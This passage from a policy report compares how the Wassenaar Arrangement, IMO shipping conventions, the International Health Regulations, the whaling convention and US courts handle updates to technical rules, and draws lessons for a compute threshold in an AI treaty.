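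Participants also tell one another about sales they refuse. For example, if Germany refuses to license a sensitive dual-use machine for a buyer outside the group, and Italy approves essentially the same sale within three years, Italy must notify the other participants within 60 days. A country can still take business that another turned down, but the rule makes it hard to do so secretly.

The arrangement's founding document requires consensus for every decision, so any participant can block a revision of the lists. NTI describes the arrangement as lacking the veto that COCOM members had over revisions, which is true only in the sense that a government can decline to apply an entry. No mechanism enforces compliance. The participants keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders seldom learn how many proposals failed or who opposed them.

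### From a proposal to national law

Governments submit about 100 proposals at the start of each year, according to *Updating the control lists*, a training script from Expertise France, the French agency for technical cooperation. Each proposal sets out the current text, the new text, the reasons for the change and how easily officials could apply the control. Government specialists in the Experts Group discuss the proposals in April and June and again in September, when they take a final binding vote. The General Working Group, which handles policy, then considers the resulting list, and the plenary approves it in December. Adoption therefore takes most of a year, and a proposal that misses one cycle must wait for the next.

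The 2005 proposal for a new measure of computer performance shows how quickly the process can run. The American defence and energy departments assessed the old measure in 2004. The United States proposed a replacement in April 2005, the plenary agreed it in December, and it became American law on 24 April 2006, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The update lag was about twelve months, slightly shorter than the minimum for any of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. However, the United States had both proposed the change and prepared the rule that carried it out.

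Participants have agreed to apply list changes as soon as possible and have set no deadline. The time they need depends on domestic procedure:

| Where | What has to happen after the plenary | Months to legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Bureau publishes a rule | About 6 to 10 for most changes agreed in 2014–2016 |
| EU, dual-use goods | The Commission adopts a regulation, and the Council and Parliament have two months to object | About 11 for the changes agreed in 2024 and 2025 |
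| France, munitions | The Council updates an EU list, the Commission adopts a directive in 24 languages, and France amends a decree | 13 to 16 |

The American range comes from rules issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, including *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), which appeared less than six months after the plenary. The French range follows from the calendar that Expertise France gives. The EU used to be slower. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* describes an EU list that had fallen behind the lists it was supposed to copy. Until 2014, the Council and Parliament had to pass a full regulation for each update. They then delegated the task to the Commission, which shortened the lag without changing the international procedure.

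Copying lists into national law also introduces mistakes. In 2015 the participants agreed to raise the threshold for controlling rechargeable battery cells from 300 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram. The United States changed its main entry in September 2016 but forgot to update a companion entry for cells just below the limit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), the Bureau closed the resulting gap two years later.

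### The computer-performance limit

The dual-use list controls digital computers above a certain speed. The participants have had to raise that limit repeatedly, which makes it the closest existing parallel to an AI compute threshold, although it applies to a machine's speed rather than the total computation used in a training run.

Until 2006 the United States expressed the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to the Bureau, the US national-security level was 260 MTOPS until 1998 and then 2,000. In March 2002 the Bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), raised one of its computer controls to 28,000 MTOPS, which it described as the multilaterally agreed level.

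By then the measure itself was out of date. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors in home computers could do quickly for video and sound. As a result, it overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two and made a cluster of them look like a specialised supercomputer. Experts had been suggesting replacements since 1999, so changing the formula took at least six years, whereas the participants could change the threshold within one yearly cycle.

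The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). Officials take the peak speed of each processor in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), counting only operations on long, 64-bit numbers. They multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's speed. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, a type built to work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A cluster of 500 ordinary processors, each running at 0.005 teraflops, has a total speed of 2.5 teraflops and an APP of 0.75 WT, which was the first limit. The Americans chose it because Chinese institutions could already build clusters of that class from off-the-shelf parts, according to the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers.

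The table shows the limit from 2005 to 2017. The third column is the limit divided by 0.3, which gives the speed of the fastest computer without vector processors that a company could export freely. The fourth column is the speed of the slowest machine on the Top500 list in November of each year.

| Plenary | Limit (WT) | Free to export up to (teraflops) | 500th-fastest computer (teraflops) | In US law | Months from plenary |
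|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.6 | April 2006 | 4 |
| December 2009 | 1.5 | 5 | 20 | June 2011 | 19 |
| December 2011 | 3 | 10 | 51 | July 2012 | 7 |
| December 2013 | 8 | 27 | 118 | August 2014 | 8 |
| December 2015 | 12.5 | 42 | 206 | September 2016 | 10 |
| December 2016 | 16 | 53 | 349 | September 2017 | 10 |
| December 2017 | 29 | 97 | 549 | October 2018 | 11 |

The first limit was higher than the speed of the 500th-ranked computer on the Top500 list. Twelve years later, the limit was less than a fifth of the speed of the computer then ranked 500th. It was also lower than the 500th computer's speed in November 2013, so it was more than four years behind. Over the whole period, the limit doubled about every 27 months, while the speed of the 500th computer doubled about every 17. The true gap is somewhat wider, because the Top500 ranks computers by measured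 speed, which is lower than their theoretical peak.

The participants waited four years before first raising the limit, then two years before each of the next three increases. From 2015 they raised it every year for a while, and by 2023 it stood at 70 WT. The participants review the lists every year, but some entries go much longer without an update. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) updated a control on microwave tubes that nobody had modernised for more than fifteen years.

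American law added to the delay by requiring the President, under a 1997 act, to send Congress a report 60 days before raising the computer limit for exports to a group of less trusted countries. According to the export control trade journal WorldECR (2017), the new limit in 2017 took effect on 25 September, about six weeks after most of the same plenary's changes. The 60 days explain little of the 19-month delay after the 2009 plenary. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the report did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, fourteen months after the participants had agreed to the change.

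The computer limit does little harm when it lags behind the market. It mostly makes exporters apply for licences to sell machines that buyers could assemble from parts, so manufacturers in every participating country want it raised. An AI compute threshold would usually need to be lowered, and each reduction would bring new companies under control. The computer limit is therefore weak evidence about whether 42 governments would agree to tighten a threshold every year or two.

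APP has also become a poor measure of performance for AI. The experts who wrote the formula left out short-number arithmetic because it inflated the ratings of home computers, but developers now train AI systems mostly with short-number arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 34 teraflops on 64-bit numbers and about 990 on 16-bit ones. APP counts only the 64-bit performance, which gives the chip a rating of about 10 WT. Governments that wanted to control AI chips had to use another measure, total processing performance, which includes short-number arithmetic.

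### Intrusion software

The December 2013 plenary that raised the computer limit to 8 WT also added spyware, a new kind of item for the lists. Activists and researchers had found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and Britain proposed controlling the trade. The United States applied the new computer limit within eight months but took more than eight years to apply the spyware entries.

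The participants defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The participants controlled the systems, equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself off the list because a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would otherwise have exported it.

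Security researchers objected that the definition described their daily work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually proves it by making the program run instructions supplied from outside, which is the second half of the definition. The researcher's explanation to the manufacturer could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Tools that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them could fall under the entries for generating and delivering such software. The participants had meant to control a handful of spyware vendors, but their definition covered a technique, regardless of the seller's purpose or customers.

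The Bureau of Industry and Security expected problems with the cybersecurity entries, so its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* left them for a separate rule planned for September 2014. The draft of that rule, published on 20 May 2015, would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that contained previously unknown flaws. A multinational company would have needed licences to discuss a flaw with its own engineers abroad. Google told the Bureau that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The Bureau received about 260 comments, most of them critical.

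According to NTI, the US government accepted in March 2016 that the participants would have to renegotiate the entries. They failed to agree on a full revision that December but succeeded in December 2017. The new text replaced "operation" and "communication with" with the narrower "command and control", and it exempted software that only delivers updates. It also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw to those who can fix it, or to respond to an attack. The US rule that carried out the other 2017 changes in October 2018 left out the main intrusion-software entries, and the American controls took effect only in March 2022. The EU had put the original, broad wording into law at the end of 2014.

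The procedure contributed to the mistake. The Experts Group consists of government officials who work in confidence, so most researchers first saw the text after the plenary had adopted it. The Bureau normally issues its Wassenaar rules in final form, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual US requirement for public comment. It published this one as a draft for comment, and the objections arrived 17 months after the plenary, too late to change the international wording easily. Because every participant then had to agree to the correction, the broad text stayed on the list for four years.

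Because the Arrangement is not binding, the United States could leave the entries unapplied without breaking a treaty, which limited the damage, at least for American researchers. Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, it would have had to apply a control it considered harmful or be in breach for eight years. Researchers elsewhere did not benefit, and a company with offices in Germany and California had to work under both regimes.

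### Russian objections since 2022

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, reports that a Russian veto kept the participants from adding several items to the lists. It also reports that they still made incremental updates, and that a growing number of states responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's participants have announced new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine, contrary to the claim in the law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has consistently vetoed additions. The 2022 plenary, held nine months after the invasion, agreed new controls on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology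 for making metal powders used in 3D printing. Russia seems to have blocked some proposals but not others, and confidentiality makes it hard to check which ones it stopped.

In December 2017 the participants, including Russia, added to the lists the blank masks used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits on chips. When European governments wanted to control more equipment for EUV masks in 2025 and 2026, they had to do so outside the arrangement.

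Russia has a practical reason to resist additions, apart from any wish to obstruct. EU sanctions forbid selling Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, and the EU copies the Wassenaar lists into that list, so each addition Russia accepts in Vienna lengthens the list of goods that European companies may not sell it. When the EU removes an item, other parts of the sanctions may still cover it, as the National Law Review points out, so Russia gains little from relaxations but loses nothing by allowing them.

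The other participants can't easily remove Russia, since it would have to agree to its own expulsion. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia, or carrying on without it, in January 2024. The article summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which concludes that Russia values its seat for the status and as a way to block proposals that would hurt it. By December 2025 the participants had neither expelled Russia nor founded a replacement.

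The plenary of 3–4 December 2025 fits the same pattern. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The participants removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement mentions no entry on quantum computers or AI chips. Several changes loosened controls. The limit for rechargeable batteries rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, its first change in ten years, and the general limit for one common class of industrial laser doubled to 2 kilowatts. South Korea is due to chair the next plenary in December 2026.

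### Controls outside the list

Governments that supported the blocked proposals began writing them into their own law. Akin names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom. In September 2024 the United States placed export controls on quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. That gave other governments a commercial reason to match the American controls. New Zealand added national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing on 30 October 2025, according to the University of Liège's export-control newsletter (2025).

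Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the Commission may add items to the EU control list only within commitments that come from membership of an export-control regime or from a treaty. If Russia stopped the Wassenaar participants from agreeing on a change, the Commission could not add it. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that member states commit themselves, as Wassenaar participants, to control the items that one participant had blocked. The Commission would treat this as the commitment that the regulation requires. This is a generous reading of the regulation, because its drafters probably had in mind commitments that the whole regime had agreed.

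The member states accepted such commitments on 23 May 2025. On 8 September the Commission adopted an update that included them, and it took effect on 15 November. The update covered quantum computers and the cryogenic electronics and cooling they need, equipment for etching chips and depositing thin layers on them, and chips with very high computing performance. The Commission put the items without Wassenaar agreement into a separate "500 series" so that exporters could identify them. The member states notified further commitments on 15 April 2026, which added the lower band of data-centre chips and more EUV equipment from 20 November 2026.

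The two rounds took about six and seven months from commitment to legal effect, compared with eleven months for changes that the plenary agrees in December. This comparison makes the new route look faster than it was, because the proposals had already spent time in Vienna before the states gave up on consensus, and the first EU-only entries came 22 months after the white paper. Now that the route exists, it is quicker than the official one, mainly because the states' commitments don't have to wait for the December plenary. It also lets the EU correct its own entries without Russia's agreement, as the Commission did in 2026 when it removed quantum computers from a general control on technology but kept the machines themselves on the list.

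In December 2015 the participants removed a control on one kind of plasma etching machine because buyers could get such machines from suppliers outside the arrangement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). Ten years later the EU added etching equipment to its list on its own authority. The two entries may not describe the same machines, but the sequence shows a risk of requiring consensus. Participants who relax a control in a friendly period may be unable to restore it in a hostile one.

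### Did consensus fail?

The Wassenaar Arrangement has arguably failed. It exists to keep its control lists current, and since 2022 it has been unable to do so for the technologies that many participants consider most important. Its plenaries have kept working on parachutes and batteries. Russia had a lasting reason to use its veto, and further meetings were unlikely to change that.

On the other reading, the arrangement's flexibility let it survive where a stricter one would have failed. Its lists were a shared minimum, so willing states could do more. The governments had already worked out draft texts in the Experts Group, and many then adopted similar controls without waiting for Russia. This reading fits the events since 2023 better, but it overstates the importance of the non-binding form. A binding treaty can also allow stricter national rules, as the Montreal Protocol does. The new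 controls worked without Russia mainly because Russia doesn't make the goods. The Dutch company ASML builds all the world's EUV lithography machines, and a few states that support the controls supply most of the other advanced equipment. If China had been a participant and the main supplier, European controls would mostly have shifted the business there.

A state that restricts exports limits what other countries can obtain, so it may gain even if one participant refuses to join in. By contrast, a state that lowers a compute threshold under an AI agreement restricts its own developers. If the members could not agree on a lower threshold, the willing ones could still adopt it, but they would hold back their own companies while the objector's companies continued as before. The objector would probably be a state with large developers.

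Adopting controls without consensus also has drawbacks within export control, because the duty to report refused licences covers only items on the Wassenaar lists. If France refuses to sell a quantum computer that is only on national control lists, the *Initial Elements* don't require it to tell the other participants, or require a participant that approves the same sale to notify anyone. Governments can exchange this information privately, but only with states they have chosen to include.

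According to Expertise France, a considerable number of countries beyond the 42 participants also apply the lists in whole or in part, or draw on them heavily. These governments can copy a single agreed text without taking sides. To control AI chips, however, they now have to choose between the American, British and European versions, and choosing one can look like joining a bloc. Some governments will do so readily. Norway, a participant outside the EU, copies the EU's list into its own law, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) expects it to adopt the 2026 additions too. A government that trades heavily with both China and the United States has more reason to leave the new entries out.

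Exporters have to deal with the differences between national texts. When EU member states began acting separately, Akin warned of a patchwork within the single market, a problem the common 500 series has largely removed. Governments outside the EU can still set their own thresholds and revise them on their own schedules. The yearly round in Vienna used to realign the national texts, but no meeting of all the participants now does this for the blocked items.

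## Silence as consent in shipping and health rules

Under tacit acceptance, a government's silence counts as agreement, as it does under the CWC's 90-day rule. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, a government can stop a change by withholding its agreement. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) switched from express to tacit acceptance in the 1970s, so the two procedures can be compared within one organisation.

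### Shipping before and after 1974

The 1960 SOLAS convention, which came into force in May 1965 according to i-law, required governments to expressly accept amendments, and none of its six sets of amendments took effect. Governments instead wrote the changes into a new SOLAS convention in 1974. It came into force in May 1980, more than 13 years after governments had agreed on the first amendments.

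Under the tacit acceptance rule of the 1974 convention, governments have at least a year to object to an amendment. Unless objections block it, it takes effect six months later. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has a similar rule, with ten months for objections and another six before the amendment takes effect. MARPOL proposals must also circulate for six months before adoption, so an update takes at least 22 months, compared with a minimum of 13 to 16 for adjustments to the Montreal Protocol.

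The procedure worked quickly for the port-security code. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States pressed IMO for rules on guarding ships and ports, and it submitted detailed proposals in early 2002. Governments adopted the code as an amendment to SOLAS on 12 December 2002 and had until 1 January 2004 to object. The code took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months after adoption and nearly two and a half years after the American proposals. Congress had set the same date for similar rules on foreign ships in American ports, so other governments had little to gain by objecting.

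Many amendments take longer than the procedure requires because governments choose a later date. A list from i-law shows that the SOLAS amendments of May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, after lags ranging from under 20 months to more than 40. IMO had decided to bring most SOLAS changes into force together every four years, so that shipyards and crews would have fewer new rules to learn. Under tacit acceptance, governments mostly choose the lag, which nobody could predict under the old rule.

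The 1974 convention also differed from its predecessor in other ways, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. But IMO's founding treaty kept the old rule, and its amendments of the early 1990s took nine and 17 years to get enough acceptances, while SOLAS amendments were taking effect on schedule. Largely the same governments were responsible for both, so the acceptance rule is the most likely cause of the difference.

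The tonnage test, under which parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage can stop an amendment, gives some states much more weight than others. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register almost half of the world's shipping tonnage, so they could stop an amendment with the help of one more large registry. The United States registers about 1 per cent and could stop one only by persuading others to object.

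### The Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025, IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the Net-Zero Framework as a draft amendment to MARPOL. It would require ships over 5,000 gross tonnes to cut their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used. Owners who missed the targets would pay for the excess, and the money would go into a fund. The United States was absent from the vote, which IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO's climate deal sets course* gives as 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions.

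The American government then campaigned against the framework. In August, it called the framework "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans" in a cabinet statement (US Department of Energy, 2025). Days before the committee met in October to adopt the text, it threatened sanctions and other penalties against countries that voted for the framework (AFP, *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax*, 2025).

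On the second day of the October meeting, the United States asked the committee to use MARPOL's other procedure, explicit acceptance. The framework would have taken effect only after two thirds of the parties, with half of the world's tonnage, had accepted it in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* records the arguments. The United States and Saudi Arabia said that the slower route suited a proposal that divided members so deeply, and the American delegation accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Supporters replied that they had designed the framework for tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this before. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". According to IMO's website, most amendments adopted under that procedure never entered into force.

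The choice of procedure mattered because the text contained fixed dates, including a first monitoring year beginning on 1 January 2028. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that under explicit acceptance some of those dates might have passed before the rules became law. *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?*, by two academics in Lloyd's List, calls the likely result a "zombie", a framework that governments have adopted but that never takes effect. Opponents could then have stopped the rules without voting them down.

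The American argument had some merit. Amendments to MARPOL usually make small technical adjustments, whereas the framework would have created a large fund and raised the cost of moving goods by sea. Several members had long doubted that an annex on air pollution could include such a charge, though IMO's legal staff had advised that it could if the parties decided to include one. A compute threshold in an AI agreement could cause the same dispute.

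Most delegations that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, including India, which called it crucial. The committee never voted on whether to keep it. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and on 17 October members agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. India and China voted for the delay. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*, Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, although all four had supported the framework in April.

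Tacit acceptance might not have saved the framework. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties voting, and the 49 states that opposed the delay were only 46 per cent of those that took a side. Some of the 57 states that backed the delay would probably have voted for adoption if forced to choose, since the framework's opponents sought a delay rather than a rejection. Even after adoption, objections from a third of the parties would have been enough to stop the framework. That is 36 states if MARPOL's air-pollution annex had 108 parties, as IMarEST reports. Tacit acceptance can keep inattentive governments from holding up a change, but the change still needs broad support.

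The vote also held up a measure that few governments opposed. The committee had packaged the framework with a new emission control area in the north-east Atlantic, where ships must burn fuel with no more than 0.10 per cent sulphur. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* confirms that neither was adopted. The committee then separated the two and adopted the control area at its spring 2026 session, after a delay of about six months. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the control area will enter into force on 1 September 2027. That is 16 months after adoption, the shortest time MARPOL allows.

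Talks on the framework resumed at the same session. In March, the United States had asked IMO to drop the framework, and a group of oil producers including Saudi Arabia and Russia had demanded that any measure rest on consensus, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee kept the draft under consideration but allowed governments to propose changes. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that, in September, observers estimated that at least two thirds of states supported central pricing with rewards for early adopters. Liberia wanted to tie the rules to the price and availability of cleaner fuels. The United States supports this proposal, and Liberia's large registry gives it influence that the United States lacks under the tonnage test.

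By late November, the American position had softened slightly. The delegation said rules starting in 2029 could be acceptable if they included no carbon tax and no IMO-run fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). The delegation also said the penalties threatened in 2025 remained available. Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside MARPOL's air-pollution annex.

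The committee met again on 30 November 2026 and extended its regular session into the day reserved for the adoption vote, which ruled out a vote that week (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). As of 3 December, governments were about to postpone adoption again and reopen the fuel targets, which would delay entry into force from 2027 to 2029 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). Any substantive change restarts the six-month circulation period. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, also said he would rather avoid another divisive vote (Cyprus Mail, *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay*, 2026). His preference suggests that the majority rule now matters less in practice, since governments are looking for a text that the United States will tolerate.

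### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out what governments must report and do when a disease could spread across borders. The World Health Organization's assembly of member states adopts changes to them, and each change binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time. A change takes effect for the other parties no matter how many states reject it, so these regulations have no equivalent of the one-third test in shipping.

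The parties used this procedure to shorten its own deadlines. Until 2024, a government had 18 months from formal notice to reject an amendment, which took effect 24 months after notice. In January 2022 the United States proposed a much shorter period, and that May the assembly settled on ten months to reject and 12 to take effect. The old deadlines applied to this change, so it came into force on 31 May 2024, according to a notice reproduced by the Government of Canada. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter deadlines and kept the longer ones.

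The next day, 1 June 2024, the assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments by consensus, according to a document on EUR-Lex. They drew on the experience of COVID-19 and added commitments on information sharing, solidarity and equity. WHO sent formal notice more than three months later, on 19 September 2024. Governments then had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, as the British government explained to the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, nearly 16 months after adoption. The old deadlines would have delayed them by another year.

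WHO members also adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which states have to ratify before it can enter into force (South Centre, 2025). Members therefore used both silence as consent and ratification for related subjects within a year.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The health secretary and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the decision in the *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025), from HHS, the US health department. They said the amendments risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy" (quoted in The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*). HHS's accompanying release (2025) claimed that WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the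 organisation cannot mandate lockdowns. He was right, because the text lets WHO issue only non-binding recommendations in an emergency.

The release's more substantial complaint was that the amendments would bind the United States unless it rejected them, even though it was already leaving WHO. The United States met the deadline, but a small health ministry could easily miss it, so some states may have stayed silent only because nobody checked. Policy Circle counts eleven rejections among the 196 parties, but that does not show how many of the others actively agreed.

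### Norway and the whaling moratorium

The oldest of these procedures is in the 1946 whaling convention. Its members can change the schedule of catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a change does not bind a government that objects within 90 days. Other governments then get extra time to object, so none has to accept a limit before knowing who else has refused.

In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Japan and the Soviet Union had the largest fleets, so the moratorium at first did not bind the states whose whaling it was meant to stop.

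Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan did so later in the 1980s, after the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights in American waters. Norway kept its objection but suspended commercial hunting after the 1987 season. When it resumed in 1993, President Clinton considered trade sanctions but did not impose them. Norwegian whalers have since taken hundreds of minke whales in most years without breaking the convention. Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that several members refused to recognise.

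The convention did not penalize opting out, so the consequences for an objector depended on how other countries responded. Japan stood to lose valuable fishing grounds and gave way. The United States threatened Norway but never carried out the threat.

### Why opponents attacked the procedure only in shipping

| Change | Adopted | Took effect | Months | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of SOLAS amendments | 1966–1973 | Never, as amendments | – | Mostly inaction |
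| Whaling moratorium | July 1982 | 1985–86 seasons | About 40 | Four states opted out |
| Port-security code | December 2002 | July 2004 | 19 | No major opponent |
| Ship energy-efficiency rules | July 2011 | January 2013 | 18 | Five votes against, including China |
| Health regulations | June 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | Eleven rejections, including the United States |
| Atlantic emission control area | Spring 2026 | September 2027 | 16 | Little |
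| Net-Zero Framework | Not adopted | 2029 at the earliest | – | The United States, Saudi Arabia and others |

Silence as consent works quickly when few states object, and most cases in the table fit that pattern. The 2011 energy-efficiency rules, also a climate measure in MARPOL, are a partial exception. IMO members adopted them by 49 votes to 5, with China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Chile and Kuwait opposed, and the rules still took effect by tacit acceptance 18 months later. A powerful state can therefore lose a vote at IMO and accept the result. However, the rules applied to new ships and let governments postpone them for up to four years, so the states that lost the vote gave up little. China also did not threaten states that voted for the rules.

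Powerful states did not always attack the procedure when they disliked a change. The United States simply opted out of the health amendments, and Norway and Japan opted out of the whaling moratorium. The United States probably treated shipping differently because an opt-out would have protected it much less there. MARPOL lets a state decline an amendment to an annex, but it also requires parties to treat ships from outside the rules no more favourably than their own. American-flagged ships would still have faced the new charges in Rotterdam or Singapore, and most goods reach American ports on foreign ships. To avoid the cost, the United States had to stop the framework for everyone, which required many allies under tacit acceptance.

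A government can also change its position on fast procedures. The United States wanted a short timetable for port security in 2002 and proposed shorter deadlines for the health regulations in 2022. By 2025, a new administration opposed both the carbon charge and the health amendments, and argued for explicit consent in shipping. A state's support for a fast procedure at adoption is therefore weak evidence that it will defend the procedure after it produces a rule the state dislikes.

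These few well-known cases cannot show how often a powerful state will attack a procedure, partly because disputes attract more attention than uncontested amendments. They do suggest when an attack is more likely. A state that can escape a change by opting out has little reason to fight the procedure, but its absence may leave the rule without effect, as happened with whaling in Norway. If other members can make opting out useless, for instance by closing their ports or markets to those that do not comply, the change has more effect but the state has more reason to fight the procedure. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same trade-off if they let a state opt out of a lower compute threshold but barred its developers from buying chips.

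## Court rulings and legislatures on changes made abroad

In 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, as the regulations allow. Even a change that a government has accepted, or could not refuse, may not take effect within the country. Treaties bind states, but licences and fines depend on national law, and in most countries someone has to give the change effect in that law. This is harder under a fast procedure, because no legislature has voted on the change.

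Legislatures can decide in advance how changes to a treaty will affect national law. A static reference ties national law to the treaty as it stood on a fixed date, so later changes have no domestic effect until the legislature acts. An ambulatory reference ties it to the current version of the treaty, so national law changes whenever the treaty does. American law on the ozone layer contains both, but the best-known ruling on the subject, *NRDC v. EPA*, concerned a kind of decision that neither covered.

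### The methyl bromide exemptions

In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it to ban developed countries from producing methyl bromide from 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt such uses as far as the protocol allowed.

In February 2003 the United States asked the parties to allow about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. At their extraordinary meeting in March 2004, the parties allowed 8,942 tonnes. Companies could newly produce 7,659 tonnes of this and had to take the other 1,283 from existing stocks. The parties also expected governments to permit new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need.

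EPA's rule of December 2004 adopted both figures in full. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA should have subtracted existing stocks from new production, kept those stocks for critical uses, and checked whether farmers could manage with less. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, wrote in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that the record suggested the stockpile was at least as large as the whole allowance for 2005. If NRDC was right about the conditions, American companies might have had no grounds for producing any new methyl bromide for these uses that year.

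In March 2006 the court dismissed the case because NRDC had not shown enough harm to its members, which left the legal status of the parties' decisions open, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). On rehearing, EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risk was a better measure than yearly risk. The two estimates of the rule's added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer were 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000 per person. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer from the rule. This was enough for NRDC to sue, and the court ruled on its claim on 29 August 2006.

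### Why the court refused to enforce the conditions

NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to act consistently with the protocol, and that the protocol leaves the scope of the exemption to later agreement among the parties, so those agreements limit what EPA may do.

The court disagreed, and looked first at the statute. In the Act, Congress had defined the Montreal Protocol as the protocol itself, adjustments the parties have adopted, and amendments in force. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and nobody claimed that they were ratified amendments.

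Judge Randolph, who wrote the judgment, then considered what would follow if the decisions were law. Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let the parties amend a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent, and he thought either would raise serious constitutional problems. American courts prefer a plausible reading of a statute that avoids such problems, so he treated the decisions as part of an "ongoing international political commitment". Other governments could press the United States to honour that commitment, but NRDC could not enforce it in court.

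The protocol's wording supported this reading. It lets the parties "decide to permit" some production but gives them no conditions to apply. The court called this an agreement to agree, which courts usually decline to enforce in contract law. It also ruled that the conditions the parties later adopted could not count as an interpretation of the protocol, because they filled a gap rather than clarifying an ambiguous word. On that reasoning, the 2021 chemical weapons decision on aerosols might carry more weight in an American court, since it interprets a phrase already in the convention.

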